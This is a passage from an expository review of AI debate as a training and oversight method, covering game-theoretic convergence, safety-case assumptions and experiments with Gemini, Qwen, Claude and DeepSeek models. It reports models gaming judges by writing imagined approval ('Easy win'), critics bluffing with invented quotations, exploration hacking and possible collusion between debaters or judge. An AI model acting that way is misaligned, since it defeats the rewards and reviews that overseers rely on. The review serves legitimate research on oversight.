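| 2 | B | A | 0.8 |
| 3 | B | B | 0.2 |
| 4 | A | B | 0.8 |

The critic then switches back to A, and the cycle starts again. The proposer averages 0.5, the same as if it had always given A or always given B, so its regret is zero, and so is the critic's. Each player's average strategy is the fifty-fifty mixture of the Nash equilibrium, but neither player uses that mixture in any round. A developer who stops training after any round keeps a proposer that always gives the same answer. To deploy the average strategy, the developer would have to save many versions of the proposer and choose among them at random.

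Debate also has far more possible moves than this game. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), each response is n bits long, so there are N = 2ⁿ possible responses. Standard learning algorithms need computing time that grows with N, so the paper assumes that each player has an optimisation oracle, which finds the best reply to the opponent's past play in a single step. Capable AI models are meant to fill this role.

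Even a perfect oracle isn't enough in general. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite shows that an efficient algorithm with such an oracle can't avoid regret of order √N, which is about 10¹⁵⁰ for responses of 1,000 bits. If the oracle adds random noise to each option's past total before choosing the highest, regret falls to the order of

$$\sqrt{T \ln N}$$

For 1,000 bits, ln N is only 693, so, ignoring constant factors, average regret per round would fall to 0.1 after about 70,000 rounds. Noise helps because a proposer that always plays an exact best reply is predictable. In the two-answer game, a critic that could predict the proposer's choice would hold the proposer to 0.2 in every round, although giving one of the two answers every time would have averaged at least 0.5.

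This result depends mostly on the oracle. Finding the best argument against a given opponent is the hard part of debate, and a language model can do it only approximately, if at all. Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which GPT-3.5 models debated and judged 100 reading questions. They added noise to the scores shown to the debaters, made the debaters' choice of words more random, or did both. With both changes, the judge chose the correct answer more often than with neither (p = 0.045, one-sided test). This is weak evidence that the changes help, because the experiment tried three variants. It also involved no training, so it hardly bears on whether training converges.

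In *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025), Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan shrink the search by assuming that each player has a small, unknown set of strategies that consistently do better than the rest. This suits debate, since most strings of words are useless as arguments. Their algorithms quickly approach a correlated equilibrium among the good strategies, meaning a joint plan, possibly with linked random choices, that neither player can gain by abandoning. Regret in the ordinary sense stays low even if no such set exists. But strategies belong to the set because they win, so it includes false arguments that reliably convince the judge as well as sound ones.

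### When the players don't know the judge's rule

As Lechner and colleagues point out, both studies let the players consult the game's payoffs through an oracle and assume that the equilibrium answer is correct. In their own model, the players know only a set of possible rules, one of which the judge follows. In each round, the proposer answers a yes-or-no question, the players argue, and the judge announces a verdict. The players never learn the true answer, and success depends on the proposer's wrong answers, not on its losses.

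The usual objective, losing as few debates as possible, is a poor one for the critic. If the proposer gives the correct answer with an irrefutable defence, the critic loses whatever it does. In the worst case this happens in every round, so all critics are equally good when judged by their worst-case losses.

Lechner and colleagues show the harm with an example in which the proposer answers a single question and chooses between two arguments. The first makes the judge announce the truth, and the second makes the judge repeat whatever the critic says. Every critic counts as optimal here, including one that echoes the proposer. Against that critic, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the second argument wins every round and never changes. The proposer starts this way with probability 1/4, so the expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at least T/4.

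They therefore judge the critic by its regret, which here means its losses minus the losses it could not have avoided. Let U be the number of rounds in which the proposer gave the correct answer with an irrefutable defence. There are no mistakes in those rounds, and exactly one player loses each round. If M is the number of mistakes, and L_P and L_C are the losses of the proposer and the critic, then

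$$M \;\le\; T - U \;=\; L_P + (L_C - U)$$

If the proposer loses rarely and the critic's regret is small, there can't be many mistakes. In the example, a critic with no regret always contradicts the proposer, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5.

Another example is meant to show that competing players can fail even with this better objective. On one special question, the judge announces the truth whatever the players argue. On every other question the answer is "no", but to win against a determined critic the proposer has to guess which of two arguments will convince the judge, and the right one varies unpredictably between questions. Cooperating players make at most one mistake, because they answer "no" to the ordinary questions and remember the judge's first verdict on the special one.

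For competing players, the worst case is a long run of new ordinary questions, in which the proposer loses half the rounds on average. A proposer that guesses afresh each time it meets the special question also loses half of those rounds, so its worst case is no worse and it counts as optimal. But if every question is the special one, it will keep getting about half of them wrong indefinitely.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that training debaters as opponents can be suboptimal, and that training cooperating agents may be a promising alternative. The example gives limited support for this. A proposer that remembers the verdict on the special question has an equally good worst case, competes just as hard and makes at most one mistake. Any training method that makes rewarded answers more likely should find that strategy quickly. The cooperating players also share the goal of making few mistakes,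 which a developer can't reward without an answer key. Rewarding both players for something easier to measure would again allow the bargains that zero-sum rewards are meant to prevent.

Their result on wrong verdicts is more worrying, and it applies to cooperating players too. For any set of possible rules, they define the debate learning dimension, d, as the smallest limit on mistakes that cooperating players can guarantee without randomizing when the judge always follows its rule. If the judge breaks the rule in k rounds, the number of mistakes can rise to the order of k times d.

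The proof uses a single question with 4d possible arguments. Either the answer is "no" and the judge always says so, or the answer is "yes" and one secret argument makes the judge say "yes". The players can test two arguments per round, so testing them all takes 2d rounds. If they alternate between the two answers during those rounds, they make d mistakes. If the judge wrongly says "no" the first k times someone uses the secret argument, the players may have to try each argument more than k times, and they can only guess until they find the secret one.

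With d at 10 and k at 100, the debaters can expect about 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the answer after each guess, 100 wrong answers add only about 100 mistakes, plus some smaller terms. Lechner and colleagues also show that debaters can keep their mistakes to at most 16kd on average. The players run 4k copies of a learner, follow the majority and show each verdict to one copy chosen at random. The k wrong verdicts can then mislead at most a quarter of the copies.

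A judge probably makes mistakes at a steady rate, so k keeps growing. If d is 10 and one verdict in ten may be wrong, the players in the secret-argument game are wrong in at least 44 per cent of rounds, which is hardly better than guessing. This is a worst case, since every wrong verdict hides the one piece of useful evidence. Random errors would do much less harm, but a critic rewarded for misleading the judge has good reason to cause errors where a correct answer would otherwise have won.

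### What a safety case has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. One of the paper's four main claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither model could gain much by switching to any other strategy. This claim has three parts.

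| What must be true | Proposed evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Models that play the solution exist and need only realistic computing power | A mathematical proof for the chosen protocol | The proof may not cover how training finds them |
| Training has settled | Further training brings little gain, and outputs look reasonable | Training can also settle in the wrong place |
| It has settled at the global solution | Algorithms can quickly solve Stackelberg games whose payoffs fit in a table | Debate is far too large for such a table |

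In the earlier three-answer example, the wrong program wins unless the critic finds the counterexample, so training could settle on that program. If the critic only tries variations on its rhetoric, none of them helps much and reward levels off. Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence against this kind of failure. They also suspect that convergence could be slow, because turning a model's intuitive knowledge into step-by-step arguments may require very large trees of subclaims.

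Buhl and colleagues are mainly concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying strategies that would earn high rewards, so that training can't reinforce them. A critic might, for instance, withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up substantial rewards. The researchers say they don't currently know how to get one. They still prefer this problem to detecting hidden goals directly, because it concerns performance on a clear objective and doesn't require defining scheming.

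One of their ideas is to freeze the proposer and train the critic further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, they would count that as evidence against exploration hacking, though a critic that was itself holding back would produce the same result. Another idea is to draw many outputs from a trusted model and keep the best, which gives a lower bound on what the trained model should have been able to find. They strongly expect that a solution will need new methods for examining a model's internals. They set aside the possibility that a model manipulates its own training updates, because their case concerns a system only slightly more capable than people. Overall, they don't think anyone could yet make a strong argument for safety on this basis.

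Collusion between the players would make the critic useless. In the two-answer game, a colluding critic would miss on purpose and let the proposer score 0.8. If it always gave the same harmless critique, c₀, the proposer would be maximising J(a,c₀), which is direct optimisation with extra text for the judge to read. Zero-sum rewards discourage collusion, since the critic earns 0.2 by missing and 0.8 by hitting. Whenever the critic tried a critique that hit, training would make such critiques more likely. Collusion would therefore last only if the critic avoided trying them, which is exploration hacking.

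The judge could collude as well if it is a model trained to predict human verdicts. It isn't a player, so the zero-sum rewards don't discourage it from colluding. Buhl and colleagues would look for evidence that the judge is unable to deceive, but they leave open whether such evidence could be convincing if the judge is very capable. With either kind of collusion, the proposer's reward would be high and steady, as it would be if the proposer had learned to give answers that no critic could fault.

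## What happened when language models were trained in the game

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained models based on Claude 2 to argue assigned sides of two-option reading questions, and trained the judge alongside them on the correct answers. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained only the debaters, and the accuracy of an unchanged judge rose by 4 percentage points. Training an adviser with no opponent brought no clear gain.

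In both experiments the researchers chose which answer each debater defended, so the results can't show whether a proposer learns to give better answers. Kenton and colleagues let the proposer write its own answer.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the frozen judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The researchers used half of them for training and the other half for testing. The judge model got about 67 per cent of the test problems right when it solved them itself. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than the proposer for most of the training.

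The judge read only the solution in one arm, the solution and a critique in another, and the solution, a critique and a rebuttal in a third. Preliminary runs with this judge showed no benefit from the rebuttal, so the main comparison leaves it out. Another run used the answer key instead of the judge to estimate how well the proposer could do with a perfect reward.

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on test problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
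|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues express this as a share of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \;=\; \frac{2.11}{4.67} \;\approx\; 45\%$$

This percentage is a rough estimate because it divides one small difference by another. It would be 23 per cent if accuracy with the critic were at the lower end of its interval, and 66 per cent if accuracy with the answer key were at the lower end of its interval. The researchers put the probability that the critic gives the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but they say this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

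Comparing peaks also makes the judge-only runs look better than they would in practice, because finding the peak requires knowing the correct answers. After their peak, these runs lost accuracy while their reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training and stayed there. A developer who didn't know when to stop training would therefore gain more from the critic than the 2-point difference between peaks. Kenton and colleagues consider this the more important result.

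They followed the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = (t - f)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{v\,(1-v)}}$$

Here t is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, f is the share of wrong answers it accepts, p is the share of all answers that are correct, and v is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of the correct answers and 6 of the wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.69. If the proposer then learns to sound more convincing without getting better at mathematics, the judge might accept 69 of the correct answers and 24 of the wrong ones. The share of all answers accepted would rise from 69 to 93 per cent, while the coefficient would fall to 0.33.

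The real judge-only runs followed this pattern, and the coefficient fell steadily. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and the reward rose less. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the proposer peaked higher with a critic because a more reliable judge let it keep learning mathematics instead of persuasion, but they don't know the exact mechanism.

The reward can also stay steady while both players improve at the same rate, or while they cycle as in the two-answer game. To check, the researchers matched each proposer with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The proposer kept improving until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and the critic until about 25 per cent. They saw no clear cycles, which suggests that training was stable, but the players may have settled short of the game's best solution. Nobody has explained why accuracy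 stopped below the level reached with the answer key.

### What the proposer and the critic learned to write

In the judge-only runs, the proposer learned to write as if the judge or an imaginary critic had already approved its solution. It did this in about 90 per cent of cases by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all cases by 60 per cent of the way through. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

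In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch a colleague knows only that the secretary has typed letter 8. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer counted only the orders in which letter 9 arrives straight after lunch and the secretary types it first, which gives 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters. Including these cases brings the total to 704. The judge accepted the proposer's solution, which surrounded its wrong answer with imagined approval, including the words "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win."

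Tricks like this spread easily because they work on any problem. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the run with the answer key did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller in the judge-only run. The researchers infer that exploiting a judge generalises more readily than mathematical skill does, so the proposer might learn to use a trick everywhere after it works on only a few problems.

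With a critic in the game, the proposer didn't develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped or not justified, which convinced the judge. It also objected to ambiguous wording, for example when a problem didn't specify whether a number had to be real, but this won it only a few of the eight votes and seldom a majority.

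Kenton and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, the task was to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer found a lower limit for a sum and assumed that the sum could reach it. The critic, limited to 100 words, replied that at this limit a cubic equation has only one real root, but the problem requires three. The judge checked the objection, found it correct and rejected the answer. In the second, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and the critic accused it of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge checked the algebra and accepted the solution.

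The judge's job in the experiment was harder than debate theory assumes because the verdict depended only on whether the final answer was correct. A flawed step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, so a judge who has confirmed the flaw may still have to solve the problem to reach a verdict. Irving and colleagues wanted one demonstrated flaw to decide the debate.

The earlier experiment by Arnesen, Rein and Michael also suggests that an opponent changes what a model learns. With training, their debaters quoted 96 per cent more text from the story. The adviser trained without an opponent quoted 70 per cent less, though that fall was barely significant. The debaters' success also carried over better to a judge they hadn't trained against. But rebuttals seem to have contributed little, since judge accuracy averaged 77 per cent for debates and 75 per cent when the judge read two one-sided cases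 side by side.

### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

If a judge can solve most of the problems alone, it may not need much help from a critic. Kenton and colleagues therefore weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. Training with the weakened judge alone went wrong sooner. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. The proposer was also more accurate with a critic than without one, and most accurate when there was a rebuttal too. In that last setup, it was nearly as accurate as a proposer trained with the normal judge and a critique alone.

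The arguments the models wrote were less encouraging. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. The proposer's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, perhaps just because it showed that the critic's claims were in dispute.

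The researchers also told only the proposer to give a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. It did so at first, though it occasionally revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy started much lower than usual, but training brought it back to a similar peak both with and without a critic. The researchers think this happened because ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was an easier way to win. Without a critic, accuracy recovered after about a fifth of the training, and the proposer then began to exploit the judge as before.

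An instruction in a prompt is a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. From the first step, training rewards the model for dropping the instruction. A model that had acquired a misleading aim in earlier training might be less likely to drop it, or might pursue it only when doing so didn't reduce its reward.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong and convincing the judge

The critic's reward stopped rising early, which could mean that it was already finding all the errors it could. To test this, Kenton and colleagues trained critics with the answer key on solutions from a frozen proposer. One critic was rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. Another was rewarded for leading the frozen judge to the right verdict, and it improved only slowly.

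So the model could often tell that an answer was wrong, but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too reluctant to change its mind, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. The second critic also had to defend correct solutions, not just attack wrong ones. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that a more knowledgeable critic would not automatically give the proposer a better reward.

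A critic that doesn't train seems to be even worse. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, keeping critics fixed while the proposer trained gave results similar to or worse than using the judge alone. They conclude that the proposer and critic have to train together. Experiments that select the best of several outputs, without any training, suggest a different conclusion.

### Why critiques needed a word limit

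All the good results with a critic depended on a word limit, because without one the critic won almost every game and ruined the proposer's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, stating the limit in the instructions and penalizing any excess in proportion to its length. The limit didn't cover the critic's private reasoning, so the critic could still look for errors at length.

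Training went similarly under all three word limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy held up.

In the notation of the game, a limit of L words restricts the critic to a smaller set of critiques:

$$\max_a \; \min_{c \,:\, |c| \le L} \; J(a,c)$$

Here |c| is the length of the critique in words. Removing critiques can never lower an answer's worst score, so a limit helps when it raises the worst scores of correct answers more than those of wrong ones. In the earlier example with three programs, suppose a very long attack would bring both the correct program A and the wrong program B down to 0.05. The proposer would have no reason to prefer A. A limit that rules out the long attack but allows the counterexample restores the scores of 0.60 for A and 0.15 for B. But if explaining B's fault took 300 words, a limit of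 150 would rule out that explanation too. Only the short rhetoric would remain, and B would win by 0.75 to 0.60.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a limited critic can't explain a subtle error in any depth. In competition mathematics, a critic can often identify a false step in a sentence or two. But a fault in a long research project may depend on several facts from different places, so the limit would probably do more harm there.

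Kenton and colleagues also think that, with present models and rules, debate training will produce a critic that exploits the judge unless something restrains it. They attribute this partly to the order of play, because the critic can fit its attack to the solution in front of it, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. They see some merit in this, as only an overwhelmingly convincing solution will survive. But the critics in their transcripts fell short of the defence attorney they had in mind. These critics used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw even when they had little evidence of one.

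### An experiment in which the judge rejected correct answers

In a smaller experiment from the same period, the critic fooled the judge without ruining the proposer's performance. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, played both proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, an older set of competition problems. The shorter version of the game ended after the critic replied to the solution, while the longer one added a response from the proposer and a final reply from the critic.

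Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate produced a final accuracy between those of judge-only training and training on the true answers. But in the longer version, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to use harsh language to call every solution incomplete or inadequate. Sometimes it first agreed with the proposer and then attacked the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

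This evidence is limited because each condition had only one random seed, and the experimenters had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for judge-only training. When they used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge as well, the different kinds of training gave almost the same proposer accuracy. The stronger judge also came to reject more correct answers, though more slowly.

The proposer could improve while the verdicts got worse because harshness that lowers every score equally doesn't change which solutions score best. The training method also ignored any such drop, because the proposer wrote several solutions to each problem and each solution's reward was compared with the average for that problem.

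The two experiments still seem to give conflicting results on whether debate keeps a judge reliable. Kenton and colleagues think the results differ mainly because the tasks differed in difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise correct solutions to them, which they believe is why the experimenters had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (several hundred words). The Gemini model still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

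The Qwen experimenters blame the rules of the game, under which the critic could gain by attacking correct solutions, lost nothing by being dishonest and always spoke last. They suggest penalising the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both players write their final statements at the same time.

Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Kenton and colleagues' critic overwhelmed the judge on harder problems when its critiques had no length limit, so an easy task can't be the only cause. Their critic also spoke last in the main comparison, and the judge remained reliable. Two other differences probably matter. The Gemini critic had at most 150 words, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite checked the mathematics step by step, which made it harder to persuade than Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody has reported an experiment that changed one of these factors at a time,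 which could settle the question.

### Testing the critique outside the game

A critic with a word limit can still lie. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an external validator, rather than a judge's opinion, to check each critique. The critic names one specific thing that is likely to be wrong with an answer, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and the validator tests that claim. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the proposer 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

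The objective has the same form as idealised debate:

$$\max_a \; \min_c \; R(a,c)$$

R(a,c) is 1 if answer a passes the check c that the critic proposes, and 0 if it fails. An answer is completely correct if it passes every possible check, so its lowest value of R is 1. The formula no longer includes J, the judge's impression of the exchange, so the critic can't gain anything by sounding confident, and the proposer gets the reward if the critic invents a fault.

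For biographies, the validator compared the disputed statement with Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues trained models on 120 people and tested them on 50 others. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B writing eight sentences about each person.

| Training method | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 65.3% | – |
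| Learned reward model | 23.31 | 8.92 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.10 | 3.84 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Checking the critic's choice | 24.33 | 3.03 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic helped mainly by reducing the number of checks. The method needed 5.7 times fewer than testing every fact, and the biographies were slightly more accurate, though they contained slightly fewer correct facts. Accuracy fell from 65.3 to 64.1 per cent at the start of training because the critic hadn't yet learned which statements were likely to be wrong.

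For programs, where nobody can list every possible test, the critic proposed test cases. Wu and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems and ran about 192,000 tests. The method they compared theirs with used about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million tests. With far less data, their method scored slightly higher on average over several programming benchmarks. It scored 53.2 per cent against 52.3 when training started from a base model, and 56.6 against 55.9 when it started from a model already trained to follow instructions.

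The researchers also tried a critic that didn't learn. In programming, the share of its test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent as the proposer learned what the critic usually looked for. The share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39 per cent. In biographies written by the smaller Qwen3-4B, 82.5 per cent of facts were correct with the fixed critic, compared with 81.7 per cent with the one that kept training, but the proposer achieved this by saying less, and its biographies had 17.8 correct facts instead of 21.6. A critic that can only name false statements can't object to what a biography leaves out, so training with any such critic may favour short, cautious answers.

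The design depends entirely on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its results with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7 per cent, below the untrained model's 61.9 per cent. Where a reliable validator exists, the critic reduces the effort of using it. Many tasks that motivated debate have no such validator, because deciding whether a criticism is fair also takes judgment.

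### Criticising the critiques

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language fall between these cases. No program can reliably check them, but experts can usually agree on whether a stated flaw is real. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read a proof, list its flaws and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's:

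$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. The verifier is rewarded for being accurate, not for defeating the proof, so it isn't a critic in a zero-sum game. But if an expert has given a proof 0, the verifier earns the full reward by answering 0, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist and it has missed the real one.

To fix this, Shao and colleagues trained another model, a "meta-verifier", to predict how experts would rate the accuracy of the verifier's critiques. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented reason no longer received a high reward. The meta-verifier's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were as accurate as before. These ratings may somewhat overstate the gain, because they were also part of the reward.

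The proposer then trained against the improved verifier. It had to write a proof and assess it honestly, because earlier it had tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. The proof's score made up 76 per cent of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment 24 per cent. A proposer could earn 0.24 for a worthless proof if it admitted the proof was worthless, but earned nothing if it claimed the proof was perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earned 1.

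As the proposer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues found a way to label these without experts. The verifier examines each new proof many times. Whenever it reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the flaw is real and goes by the majority. If enough of the harshest critiques pass this check, the proof gets their score. If no reported flaw is real, the proof counts as correct. The remaining proofs go to an expert or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely, and spot checks found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. Like debate, the procedure relies on the idea that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one.

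The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert graders. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. To get these results, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem, examined each one 64 times and rewrote the best for up to 16 rounds. The scores therefore reflect heavy checking during problem-solving as well as training. Shao and colleagues don't report how good the proofs would have been without the meta-verifier, so its benefit to the critiques is clearer than its benefit to the proposer.

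Shao and colleagues' verifier resembles the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained to classify solutions, which learned quickly because it didn't have to persuade anyone. Using such a model directly as the source of reward avoids the problem of a judge that is hard to persuade. But both models learned from labels that came from people or an answer key. Shao and colleagues could phase out the experts only after they had scored the first proofs and critiques.

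## How strong the critic must be, and whether the judge uses it

Idealised debate judges an answer by its strongest possible critique, but no real critic can search every critique to find it. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. When Kenton and colleagues kept the critic fixed during training, the proposer did no better than with the judge alone, which suggests that the critic must improve with the proposer. But in experiments that select among outputs without training, an ordinary prompted critic has given almost all the benefit of a critic chosen for its most damaging critiques.

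The example with three programs shows how both results could be right. With rhetoric alone, the critic lets the wrong program B beat the correct program A by 0.75 to 0.60. Suppose that one attempt at a critique finds the counterexample to B with probability p. A critic that makes m attempts and uses the most damaging one then has it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

Whenever the critic has the counterexample, B's score drops from 0.75 to 0.15. A's score stays at 0.60 because the strongest critique of A is rhetoric, which is always available.

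| Chance of success in one attempt, p | Chance in ten attempts | B's average score, one attempt | B's average score, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 89% | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.74 | 0.69 |

When half of all attempts succeed, a single attempt brings B's average below 0.60, and further attempts don't change the winner. When one in five succeeds, the extra attempts do change the winner. When one in a hundred succeeds, B still wins after ten attempts, and the critic would need 29 for A to win. An experiment that finds no benefit from a stronger critic may therefore have used flaws that were either very easy or very hard to find.

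### A search over answers, critiques and rebuttals

Arcadia Alignment varied the strength of the proposer and the critic separately, without training either. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. The judge was a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, which answered only "yes" or "no".

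The researchers scored this tree starting from the rebuttals. For each critique, they calculated the average score if the proposer picks the best of r rebuttals. For each answer, they then calculated the average score if the critic picks the most damaging of m critiques. Finally, they calculated how often the highest-scoring of n answers would be correct. All three steps use the best-of-n formula given earlier, with the ranking reversed for the critic. One tree therefore gives results for every combination of strengths, from a critic that submits its first attempt (m = 1) to one that submits the most damaging of ten.

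The 28 questions were programming problems, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and proofs in Lean. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in more than 5 but at most 60 per cent of attempts, so that selection could improve the results.

On the programming problems, selecting for the judge's score alone made the answers more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic made the proposer win less often but answer correctly more often. The critic also reduced exploitation of the judge on Lean proofs. It was less necessary on the puzzles, because selecting for the judge's score alone had already raised accuracy by 20 percentage points.

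Making the critic stronger barely affected accuracy. On all three tasks, the proposer was about as accurate against a critic that submitted its first attempt as against one that submitted the most damaging of ten. Selecting the best rebuttal made no clear difference either. Having a rebuttal at all raised accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, where the proposer also won more often. Without running a line of Lean, it is hard to settle by argument whether it works, which may have helped confident defences of broken proofs.

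Several checks support the main pattern. A debate gives the judge more text written by a strong model, so Arcadia Alignment also let the proposer think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but on Lean the extra thinking helped more than the critic did. Letting the judge reason before answering changed little, except that it raised accuracy when there was no critic. Results were similar with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions drawn at random from those Sonnet sometimes got right.

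### What the average hides

The critic that submits its first attempt is stronger in this experiment than it sounds. Its score for an answer is an average over all 50 critiques, so a single lucky or unlucky critique hardly affects the result. A follow-up posted with Arcadia Alignment's results measured separately how much it helps to average over more critiques and to pick the most damaging one. Averaging helped a lot, but picking the most damaging critique helped very little except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

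A prompted critic was good enough when the researchers sampled it many times and averaged the scores, which is a narrower result than "any competent critic will do". In training, the proposer's updates also average over many debates, but each answer may receive only one critique, so its reward is much noisier.

The effect of a stronger critic also varied by question. Having the critic choose its most damaging critique helped on five of the ten programming problems. On those five, only some of the critic's attempts found an input that made the program fail, as in the middle row of the table above.

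One problem is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped tree with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1) because it gave the right answer, 20, in the sample case with N = 2 and M = 2. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on two arms of length 1, for which it gives 6. The critic miscalculated the true answer as 6 too, reported a match, and then argued only that such a simple formula was unlikely to be right. The judge still gave the program a score of 0.59. A stronger critique based on the same case gave the true answer as 4 and brought the score down to zero.

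The true answer is 5, since the first step reaches one end and the walk then needs four more steps on average to reach the other. So the stronger critique had found an input on which the program fails, but misstated the correct value. The error didn't matter for the verdict, but it suggests that the judge, which had to answer in one word, was responding more to the form of a counterexample than to the arithmetic.

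On another problem, selecting the most damaging critique lowered the proposer's accuracy. The program looked for the cheapest mix of two machines with a search that could miss the minimum. Even the strongest critique contained no failing case. The critic worked through two sets of numbers, found the program right on both, and asserted that a carefully chosen case would break it. When the critic can't find real counterexamples, selection can only favour the critiques that sound most damaging, and these may hurt correct answers as much as incorrect ones.

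The experiment could easily have missed a small overall benefit. When the critic picks the most damaging of ten critiques drawn from a pool of 50, the top five in the pool receive about 65 per cent of the weight, so each estimate depends on a handful of texts. The confidence intervals widened as the critic grew stronger, and Arcadia Alignment calls the question unresolved. To save money, the experiment also gave the debaters no private reasoning. A critic often named and withdrew several supposed flaws before it found a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. A critic that could think first might have gained more from the same number of attempts.

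### Near-perfect critics in image experiments

Experiments with images test the other extreme, with critics close to the ideal. In the first, in 2018, Irving and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. Its accuracy was 59.4 per cent with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four. It then served as the judge, with no further training. An honest player claimed the true digit and a liar claimed another, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

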